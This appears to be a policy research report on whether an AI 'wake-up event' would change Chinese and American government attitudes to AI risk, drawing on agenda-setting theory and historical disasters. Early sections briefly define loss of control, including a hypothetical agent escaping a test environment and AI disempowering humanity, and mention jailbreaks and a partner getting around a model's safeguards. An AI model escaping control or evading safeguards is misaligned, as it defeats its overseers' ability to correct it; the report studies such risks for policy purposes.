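# What would change government attitudes to AI risk in China and the United States, and the role of a wake-up event

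## Wake-up events and who decides AI policy

China and the United States develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both governments want more AI for economic growth and national power, and both have officials who call it dangerous. Which view prevails may depend on events. If an AI system disabled a regional power grid tomorrow and its operators needed two days to stop it, policy would change only if the people who decide it changed their minds about how fast AI should advance. In Beijing, those people are Xi Jinping and a few other Communist Party leaders. In Washington, they are the president or enough members of Congress to overrule him. A worried speech would be weak evidence that any of them had changed their minds, since speeches are easy to give. Keeping a powerful model off the market while the rival country released one would be much stronger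 evidence.

The same leaders might also draw the opposite lesson. A president who sees an AI system shut down a power grid may decide that his country needs such a system first, and order his agencies to develop one faster. Knowing that a government is alarmed is therefore not enough to predict whether it will race or show restraint.

### What counts as a wake-up event

A wake-up event is an incident or demonstration that makes a danger vivid to people who can change policy. The clearest example is an accident in which people lose their lives, their money or a service they depend on, and AI's role is hard to deny. It can also be a demonstration, without victims, in which an AI system does something officials had thought was years away. Expert evidence, such as test results, reports and warnings from scientists whom leaders trust, works more slowly.

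Of these, demonstrations are the hardest to predict government reactions from, because they show AI's benefits as well as its dangers. When the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese leaders learned mainly that their country had fallen behind. Regulators then relaxed their controls so that Chinese companies could catch up, according to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

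Expert evidence identifies the danger more clearly but is easier to ignore. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that leading Chinese academics signed an international statement in May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, told a conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Neither warning stopped the push for faster development. Experts may have more influence just after an accident, when ministers need to know whether the software or its operator was at fault.

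A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a browser or computer code, to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can make mistakes that directly affect the world. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. A government can order a company to switch off a model on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded copies.

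Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. Some writers, including Barnett and Scher (2025) in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reserve the term for AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of its own goals, with human extinction as the likely result. An agent that escapes a test environment for a weekend meets the first definition but falls far short of the second. Officials can accept that such an escape happened and still doubt that AI will disempower humanity. Much of the disagreement over what any incident proves comes from the gap between these two kinds of event.

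### Three theories of how events change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea of the focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden, uncommon and harmful, it strikes an identifiable place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at the same time. The timing matters because defenders of existing policy cannot manage the news, and groups that already wanted change have an opening to push for it. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law that had been stalled for years. AI incidents often fit the definition badly, because many happen inside a company's systems, harm nobody in particular, and reach the public weeks later in the company's own account.

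John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) puts less weight on the event. Kingdon described three largely separate streams: problems that officials notice, remedies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning the public mood, elections and who holds office. Policy changes when the three meet, during a short period he called a policy window. The remedy is often older than the problem. American advocates of mass transit, for example, promoted it first as an answer to traffic jams, then to pollution, and then to the energy shortage of the 1970s. On this account, a frightened government turns to whatever proposal is ready, and if none is ready, the window closes without a change in policy.

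In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies barely change for decades and then change very fast. They attributed the long periods of stability to small groups of officials, legislators and companies who control an issue and share a favorable view of it. Change comes when that view turns negative and outsiders (other committees, courts, state governments) claim authority over the issue, with each move encouraging the next. Their leading example was civilian nuclear power in the United States, which was already losing its good public image and political protection before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

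The theories can all be true at once, but someone using them to anticipate a change in AI policy would look for different things. Someone using Birkland's theory would look at the incident itself and who it harmed. Someone using Kingdon's would look at which bills and draft rules were already available, and someone using Baumgartner and Jones's would look for new agencies and committees trying to take over the issue. All three theories grew out of American politics, which has a free press and many competing authorities. In China, the party can decide what the public learns about an accident, and Kingdon's stream of politics is limited to the judgment of a few people. How well the theories apply in each country has to be judged from its historical record of disasters.

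### Who decides in China

Xi and the Politburo, the party's roughly two dozen most senior leaders, set the direction of China's AI policy through plans, study sessions and the decisions of party meetings. In July 2024 one such meeting called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" but did not specify which risks the system should cover. Ministries turn instructions like this into rules, and which ministry leads is a fair guide to what the leadership wants at the time.

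The Carnegie Endowment traces how leadership of China's AI policy has shifted between government bodies. Under the 2017 national AI plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated policy, with plentiful funding and few rules. From 2020, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which began by managing internet content, took charge and wrote regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, gained influence after ChatGPT's release. It was the second of seven signatories to the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC, and the order of signatures is one measure of influence in Beijing. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has its own research institutes, some of which test models.

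Carnegie sees a cycle behind these shifts. Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, as in 2021, when growth reached 8.4 percent. It relaxes control when it feels weak, as after 2022, when growth fell to 3.1 percent and ChatGPT had just exposed the gap with American companies. If this is right, the same accident would produce a harsher response when Beijing feels confident than when it feels anxious. But the pattern is based on only a few policy changes since 2017, and the two drivers have diverged since early 2025, when the company DeepSeek brought Chinese models to the frontier while the economy stayed weak. Carnegie concludes that Beijing's moves have become harder to anticipate.

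The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage agency under Chen Yixin, has reason to see AI first as a question of foreign spying and leaked secrets. AI companies already face security controls of this kind. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly surrendered their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets, and authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors before they meet the firm's leaders. These measures protect AI as a national asset, and would make sense even if the government thought the technology was perfectly safe.

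The people in China who speak most openly about catastrophe are advisers. Several of them back the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities and research institutes that debuted in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. They include Yao; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI risk. They have access to leaders, but CnAISDA has no power over companies and, as of mid-2025, did not itself test models. Singer and colleagues judge that the government supported it mainly to gain a seat in international discussions, though they also read a speech by Xi as a sign that the group may be influencing the leadership. In Kingdon's terms, the advisers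 supply remedies, but adopting one depends on someone above them wanting it.

### Who decides in the United States

American authority over AI is more scattered, but President Donald Trump currently holds much of it, and his position has been steady. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, opens by saying that America leads partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) adds that Trump regards the industry as vital to global competition and as an engine of the stock market. To change his position, an incident would have to matter more to him than both considerations.

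Trump's own arrangements for AI policy date from the autumn of 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page accord in which six technology companies volunteered to adopt safety controls and audits. It also describes an order telling the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though the new term does not mean AI beyond human ability. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, with a report on risks and opportunities due after 120 days.

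The force gives security agencies a leading role. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among its members. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, runs the committee on reporting and response. His job includes working out how AI companies should warn the government of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Bad news about AI will therefore tend to reach the president from intelligence and defence officials, who habitually ask what a rival could do with it.

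The Commerce Department has a strong policy tool in export control, which lets it forbid a company to make a product available to foreigners. Its testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is a weak one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to the White House.

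Congress can give such powers a permanent basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. From January 2027 the Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but most Senate bills need 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with every member voting the Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. If a wake-up event persuaded only Democrats, the president could still block legislation with a veto.

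States can act without such a majority in Washington. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, now that Democrats have won 30 governorships and many candidates have promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. None of the three bills would override stricter state laws. States can regulate companies that do business within their borders, though they cannot negotiate with Beijing or control exports.

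### Four levels of response

Government steps on AI risk can be graded by what they commit the government to do. A statement is the lowest level. Xi told a Politburo study session in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges, while his government was urging hospitals, factories and local authorities to adopt it faster. His warning gave information about what the leadership was hearing, but it did not oblige anyone to act. The White House accord also belongs near this level, despite its signatures, as long as a company can break it without penalty.

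A new institution goes further, because it gives some people a continuing reason to raise the subject. CnAISDA and the American testing centre are both examples, though the American centre's recent troubles show that creating an office does not guarantee its influence.

Binding rules come next, such as China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued in July 2023. The CAC's draft that April had demanded "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs, a standard no developer could meet. The final text was softer after scholars and companies objected. The measures show that Beijing will bind its AI companies, but because they mainly targeted politically sensitive content, they are very weak evidence of how seriously it takes loss of control.

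The highest level is costly restraint, which means giving up or delaying an AI capability that the government or its companies want, for the sake of safety. The clearest American case so far began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the stated reason was national security, after a government partner found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied, and both models went offline worldwide. The shutdown cost the company money, and critics complained that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up.

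The case is limited evidence of a change of mind. Officials were worried about people misusing the models, and most of the burden fell on one company. The controls were also short-lived. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the department lifted them on 30 June, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the release as strengthening American leadership in AI. Neither side has described what technical changes secured the reversal, so it is unclear whether the models had become safer or the government had become less worried.

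## How earlier scares changed American and international policy, 1957–2020

Technology frightened the American government many times before AI did. Of seven well-known cases, some led the government to accept limits on what its armed forces or companies could do, and others led it to try to move faster.

| Event | First policy change | Furthest response | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | New military research agency, after 4 months | New institutions and laws, all meant to speed up technology | Yes |
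| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Moscow–Washington hotline, after 8 months | Costly restraint: no nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Yes, but testing went on underground |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Pause in reactor permits, within months | Binding safety rules | Yes |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, after 28 months | Costly restraint: cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals | Yes, and governments tightened it |
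| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two international conventions, after 5 months | Binding rules on warning other countries; a few countries gave up reactors | Yes |
| 11 September 2001 | Authorization of military force, within a week | New institutions and binding rules, which widened state power | Mostly |
| COVID-19, from December 2019 | American travel limits, within weeks | Emergency rules; a pandemic treaty after 5 years | Emergency rules ended; the US stayed out of the treaty |

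### Sputnik and the missile crisis

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but Americans worried more about the rocket that launched it, because a similar rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower, who had secret photographs of Soviet bases, thought the alarm was exaggerated. He tried to calm it but could not, especially after an American rocket blew up on its launch pad that December with the press watching.

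In February 1958 Eisenhower's administration set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund military technology. That summer he signed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency, and in September the National Defense Education Act, which put about a billion dollars into student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. In the pattern Kingdon described, supporters of federal money for education had failed for years to get it through Congress, and succeeded once they could call it defence.

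Fear of a Soviet lead in missiles lasted longer than the evidence for it. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By late 1961, satellite photographs showed that the United States was well ahead, but Kennedy continued with a large missile build-up.

In October 1962 American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to nuclear war. They had trouble exchanging messages, and one letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took roughly 12 hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to install a direct teletype link, the hotline. In August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

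The test ban was a real restraint because both militaries gave up tests they wanted, but it was the less demanding of two possible bans. Diplomats had been negotiating since 1958, and a ban on all tests failed because the two sides could not agree on inspections. They went on to explode more than a thousand devices underground. Soviet leaders also seem to have concluded from their retreat in Cuba that they needed many more missiles, and by about 1970 they had caught up with the American number. The crisis therefore led to both the test ban and a missile buildup. Further restraints followed with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

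### Reactors and the ozone layer

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operator mistakes partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant released very little radiation, and nobody has been able to measure any harm to health, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) cites polls in which support for building more reactors fell from 57 to 46 percent within two months, while opposition rose from 30 to 45 percent.

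The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, stopped granting construction permits while it studied the accident. Congress was reluctant to do more. In June the House of Representatives voted 235 to 147 against a proposal to withhold operating licenses in states without an approved evacuation plan. In November it voted 254 to 135 against a six-month freeze on construction permits, although this would have affected at most eight plants. The House did vote 350 to 10 for more money for the NRC's on-site inspectors.

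In December 1979 the industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their safety records so that badly run plants face pressure from the rest. New rules on training and emergency planning raised costs, and the NRC approved no new reactors until 2012. The accident was not the only reason for this gap. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes in *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) that power companies had already cancelled many planned reactors before 1979.

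The ozone scare developed more slowly. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers delayed broader limits for a decade. In May 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

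Governments signed the Vienna Convention two months before this discovery became public, although AI Impacts credits the discovery with both that treaty and the Montreal Protocol. The convention did not limit CFCs. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later tightened the target to a near-total ban, and use of ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by 98 percent since 1990. President Ronald Reagan's administration, which usually opposed regulation, was among the protocol's strongest supporters.

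Chernobyl led to treaties much faster. After a reactor exploded there on 26 April 1986, Soviet officials kept quiet until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. One requires countries to warn others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other makes it easier to send help.

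The conventions were agreed impressively quickly, but neither required any country to close or rebuild a reactor. Countries that gave up reactors acted alone, as Italy did after a referendum in 1987. American policy barely changed. The NRC argued that American reactors' different designs and strong containment buildings already dealt with the causes of the accident. Officials can dismiss a foreign accident when they think the technology involved is worse than their own.

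### 11 September and COVID-19

Al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Congress authorized military force within a week and took about six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. It acted that quickly partly because law enforcement agencies had been asking for many of those powers for years. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which had played no part in the attacks. Most of the new powers lasted. Congress did not end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records until 2015, two years after the contractor Edward Snowden exposed it.

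A smaller scare that autumn is closer to the AI case. Somebody posted letters containing anthrax, which killed five people. The government responded by spending billions of dollars on biodefence, which gave many more laboratories and people access to dangerous pathogens. The FBI later concluded that the anthrax had come from an American army laboratory that did biodefence research.

COVID-19 killed millions of people, far more than all the other events in the table combined. The United States restricted travel from China in January 2020 and then paid companies to develop vaccines at record speed. Countries took much longer to agree on how to prevent the next pandemic. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted it in May 2025. The United States did not take part, the WHO cannot enforce the treaty, and negotiators left the rules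 on sharing pathogen samples for later.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody could establish where the COVID-19 virus came from. Restricting gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, was the obvious remedy if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but it would not address the cause if the virus came from animals. AI Impacts found no significant policy change on such research by the end of 2023. In May 2025, Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. The evidence about the virus's origin had not changed much, but Trump, who blamed a laboratory, had returned to office.

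### Why some scares start a race

Sputnik frightened Americans because a rival had something they wanted. AI Impacts uses "Sputnik moment" for an event that makes a country change course because it realizes that competitors have a technology it lacks. Restraint would have been an odd response, since giving up American rockets would have done nothing about Soviet ones. With Three Mile Island and the Antarctic ozone hole, by contrast, the danger came from products that American companies made and American officials could regulate.

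The origin of a danger only partly explains how governments respond. During the missile crisis of 1962, each side feared the other's weapons, as in 1957, but they afterwards agreed to limits. The difference may be that leaders in 1957 saw only that they might lose the competition, while in 1962 they saw that the competition itself could kill them. An AI scare could resemble either one. If a Chinese model broke into American military networks, many officials would want a better American model. The two governments would have more reason to agree on limits if models on both sides attacked each other's networks without orders.

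Racing also wins domestic political support more easily than restraint. After Sputnik, the armed forces, universities, aerospace companies and schools all received money, and hardly anyone had to give anything up. Restraint usually hurts an obvious loser, such as a chemical company or a reactor builder, that will lobby against it.

### What the statistics show

We can't learn how often disasters change policy from famous cases, because historians tend to pick disasters that did. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents more systematically. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, he sets out a model that explains attention to a disaster by its media coverage, its damage and deaths, its scope, how many people join the debate and what they think of existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. He thinks this is because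 there is more politics around earthquakes.

According to those slides, congressional witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake mostly talked about relief for victims. Witnesses focused on the national program for reducing earthquake damage only when they had no particular earthquake in mind, which should worry anyone who hopes for prevention. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) also found that most focusing events change which issues dominate their field, and that interest groups then try to widen the issue or contain it. These findings are about attention, which may not lead to a law.

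Kahn tested whether disasters change how politicians vote. He took 380 environmental votes in the House between 1973 and 2002 from the scorecards of the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group. Fifteen of them came soon after one of five disasters: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the gas leak that killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, and the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State. He compared each member's votes on those 15 bills with the same member's votes on other environmental bills that year.

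Support fell by 5.4 percentage points on average, when it should have risen if disasters had changed politicians' minds. Members were also 2.1 points more likely to miss the vote. Kahn suspects that disasters encourage environmentalists to propose stricter bills. The sponsors of the disaster bills had voted for the environmental side 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.9 percent for sponsors of other bills. When he controlled for the sponsor's voting record, using a slightly shorter run of years, the fall shrank to less than one point and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that disasters affect which bills Congress votes on more than how its members vote.

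Support also varied widely around the average. It was 15 points higher than usual on bills about Love Canal and 27 points lower on bills about Chernobyl. After disasters, liberals moved towards regulation and conservatives away from it. Members who took no corporate campaign money became 5.7 points more likely to support the disaster bills, but each additional ten percentage points in the corporate share of a member's campaign money cut that likelihood by 7.5 points. Attention also faded quickly. Three Mile Island was mentioned 52 times in congressional hearings during the Congress sitting at the time of the accident, and three times during the Congress eight years later.

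The study probably understates the effect of disasters, because the scorecards leave out votes on which nearly everyone agreed. They omit the House's 375–5 vote to pass its long-stalled oil-spill bill after *Exxon Valdez*. A vote that lopsided may be the best sign that a disaster changed minds.

Evidence from other countries is no more encouraging. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries whose governments had graded their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Countries that suffered unusually many or severe floods, storms and other natural hazards between 2007 and 2011 did not improve more than the others in the following four years. Grades rose in 63 of the countries, but the link with disasters was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan had both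 suffered unusually severe disasters, but Chile's grade rose sharply while Japan's hardly moved.

These results rely on governments' assessments of themselves, which are not very reliable, and they concern natural disasters such as floods, so they may not carry over to technological accidents. They are still evidence against the idea that a worse disaster will bring a bigger reform. However, a small average effect could include a few very large ones, and the hope is that an AI wake-up event would be one of them.

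Leaders have limited time for disasters abroad. Alexandrova (2015), in *Upsetting the agenda*, found that foreign crises were more likely to reach the European Council, where the European Union's heads of government meet, if people had caused them, they killed more people or they happened nearby. The earthquake in Haiti in January 2010 killed over 200,000 people, but leaders did not discuss it at their next summit, which dealt only with Greek debt. Distrust may also reduce the effect of disasters on policy. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, published in 2026, argues that misinformation and polarization during COVID-19 weakened the power of such events to draw attention to wider issues.

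### Four conditions for restraint

The scares that led to restraint tended to share four conditions: nobody disputed the cause, somebody had already drafted a remedy, powerful industries could afford it, and rival countries faced the same danger. Each condition helped in some cases but has at least one important exception.

Chernobyl is the best example of a scare with a clear cause, since scientists could trace the fallout to a single Soviet reactor. COVID-19 shows how long governments can argue when the cause is unclear. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still debating whether CFCs or unusual weather had produced the ozone hole. The research flights over Antarctica that largely settled the question were still under way the week of the signing. Governments acted because they already had enough evidence that CFCs were dangerous in general.

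A scare can lead governments to restrict a technology that did not cause it. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed, among the events behind Europe's effective moratorium on genetically modified crops, but rates the disease's relevance to those crops as low. Governments may also respond weakly when the cause is clear. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, everyone knew which reactors had failed, but the IAEA's members adopted only a voluntary action plan.

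Having a remedy already drafted seems to matter most for how quickly governments act. Before Chernobyl, the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on accident warnings and emergency help, so its staff could turn existing text into conventions. The Soviet Union was also a member, and both Cold War blocs trusted the agency's experts. Without such a body, even simple treaties take longer. The treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even though its supporters had designed the negotiations to be fast.

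Yet the nuclear industry founded an inspection institute within nine months of March 1979, without having a plan for one ready. When COVID-19 struck, the WHO and many national pandemic plans already existed, and governments had strengthened the WHO's emergency rules after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Rich countries still bought up vaccines before poor countries could get them.

The cost to industry is probably the most useful of the four for predicting what a government will do. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl cost reactor owners almost nothing. A commenter on So8res's LessWrong post *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) recalls the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really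 wants to have them". His examples were chemical weapons, CFCs and human cloning.

Other readers offered nuclear weapons as a counterexample, because many countries had good reasons to want them but few have built them. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and had enough power over their allies to do it. Within the United States, Superfund, the law that followed Love Canal, shows that Congress can impose a large cost on a powerful industry. Under the House bill, taxes on oil and chemical companies provided 86 percent of a $1.6 billion clean-up fund.

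Congress did far more about waste dumps near American voters than about the much deadlier accident at Bhopal, in India. Superfund may have succeeded because so many voters lived near a dump. About one American in four lived within three miles of a Superfund site two decades later, and by 2000 the government had spent about $30 billion on the program. Bhopal killed thousands of people, but its main result in the United States was a public register of chemical releases, which cost the Environmental Protection Agency $6.6 million of its $8.4 billion budget in 2004.

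Shared danger helped the superpowers agree in 1963 and later helped countries agree on ozone, since a thinner ozone layer would cause skin cancer everywhere. COVID-19 also threatened both Americans and Chinese, but their governments spent much of the pandemic blaming each other. Each could hope to protect its own people from the virus with border controls and vaccines, whereas neither could protect them from a nuclear war. Rivals may need to believe that neither can escape a danger alone before they will accept joint limits.

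### Near misses that changed nothing

Each event in the table is famous, and several are famous because of the laws and treaties that followed. AI Impacts similarly selected events that activists had used to promote policies. Any list chosen this way will make scares look more influential than they are. A fairer test would also include events that revealed the same dangers but were then forgotten.

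In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The core was not damaged, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and the operators found the fault in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could be disastrous, but the company did not tell its other customers. At Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake. The near miss had provided nearly all the technical information that the accident did, but it had frightened nobody outside the industry.

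Secrecy can have the same effect even when people die. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued its illegal biological weapons program. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. The public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s, too late to influence the arms talks of the 1980s.

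Near misses occasionally change policy. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories may have exposed dozens of their own staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill. That October, the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS (a virus related to SARS), a small but real sacrifice for safety. The government was funding the research, so it could stop it by withholding money, and few companies had anything to lose. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after officials wrote new rules for reviewing such experiments.

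## How disasters changed technology policy in China, 2003–2021

In the United States, a disaster reaches the government through news reports, hearings and elections. In China, the Communist Party controls all three, so a disaster changes policy only if the national leaders hear of it and decide they have to act. They can then move very quickly, because no opposition party can block them.

### The route from accident to law

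The process usually starts with a cover-up. Local officials depend on their superiors for promotion, and reporting an accident can end a career. Then someone, such as a doctor, a journalist or a foreign company, exposes the problem, or the harm grows too large to hide. The premier or president visits the site or issues a written instruction, signalling to every ministry that the matter is now urgent. Dismissals follow, often within days, and let national leaders blame their subordinates. Inspectors then spend a few weeks or months checking every mine, dairy or warehouse in the country. Writing a new law takes longer, typically one to four years.

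The process can stop at any of these steps. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Drexel and Kelley, 2023) reports that at least a million people caught HIV in the 1990s by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed the evidence for years and many of them were promoted. Leaders may also fire a few people but let the dangerous practice continue. An inspection campaign has less effect once the inspectors leave, and a law achieves little where local officials profit from the companies that break it.

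In *Changing Models of China's Policy Agenda Setting* (2008), the political scientist Wang Shaoguang described six ways an issue can reach Chinese leaders, from closed-door decisions to popular pressure. Drawing on cases from the history of the People's Republic, he concluded that popular pressure was becoming more common, though he wrote before Xi Jinping tightened control of the media. Kwan Nok Chan and Shuang Zhao (2016) tested Baumgartner and Jones's theory of long stability and sudden change on Chinese government budgets. They found that spending changed more abruptly than in democracies, and argued that authoritarian governments hear about problems late, then overcorrect. If they are right, a long silence from Beijing would be poor evidence that its policy is settled.

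| Event | Official toll | First national measures | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, from November 2002 | 349 deaths in mainland China | Dismissal of the health minister and Beijing's mayor, April 2003 | Emergency Response Law, 2007 |
| Contaminated baby milk, September 2008 | 6 deaths, about 300,000 children ill | Recalls and an end to inspection exemptions, within days | Food Safety Law, 2009 |
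| Fukushima, March 2011 | None in China | Halt to reactor approvals, after 5 days | Newer designs only, and no inland reactors |
| Wenzhou train crash, July 2011 | 40 deaths | Slower trains and a halt to approvals of new lines, after 18 days | End of the railway ministry, 2013; full speed again on some lines from 2017 |
| Tianjin explosions, August 2015 | 173 dead or missing | Nationwide checks on chemical stores, within days | 49 convictions and tighter rules, but another huge explosion in 2019 |
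| Gene-edited babies, November 2018 | Three children born with edited genes | Investigation and an order to stop the work, within days | New criminal offence, in force from March 2021 |

### SARS and the Emergency Response Law

SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang found that a report on the disease reached the provincial health bureau in late January 2003 marked "top secret", and for about three days nobody authorized to open it was available. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of about 60 in one military hospital and told the foreign press.

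On 20 April the party removed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, and the government raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339. In May the State Council issued emergency rules requiring officials to report outbreaks quickly. The epidemic killed 774 people worldwide and was over by July.

Officials also began drafting a general law on emergencies in 2003. An early version would have fined news organizations up to 100,000 yuan for reporting on emergencies without permission. Journalists and scholars objected, and legislators dropped the clause before passing the Emergency Response Law in August 2007. The law forbids officials to delay or falsify reports, and divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how authorities have used these four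 phases for natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics, and recently extended them to AI.

SARS therefore led to a lasting institution, but it did much less to change how officials handle bad news. Drexel and Kelley note that the government spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another such cover-up, then lost critical weeks to concealment at the start of COVID-19. Some punishments were also temporary. Meng became governor of Shanxi province, but lost that job too in 2008, after a mine-waste dam collapsed and killed more than 250 people.

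### Milk, trains and chemicals

In the milk scandal, local officials again delayed reporting the problem, and a foreign company exposed it. Suppliers had been adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk so that it would pass protein tests. The dairy company Sanlu confirmed the contamination on 1 August 2008, a week before the Beijing Olympics opened, and told the city government of Shijiazhuang the next day. The city did not tell its superiors for more than a month. Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owned 43 percent of Sanlu, told its own government, which told the central government in Beijing.

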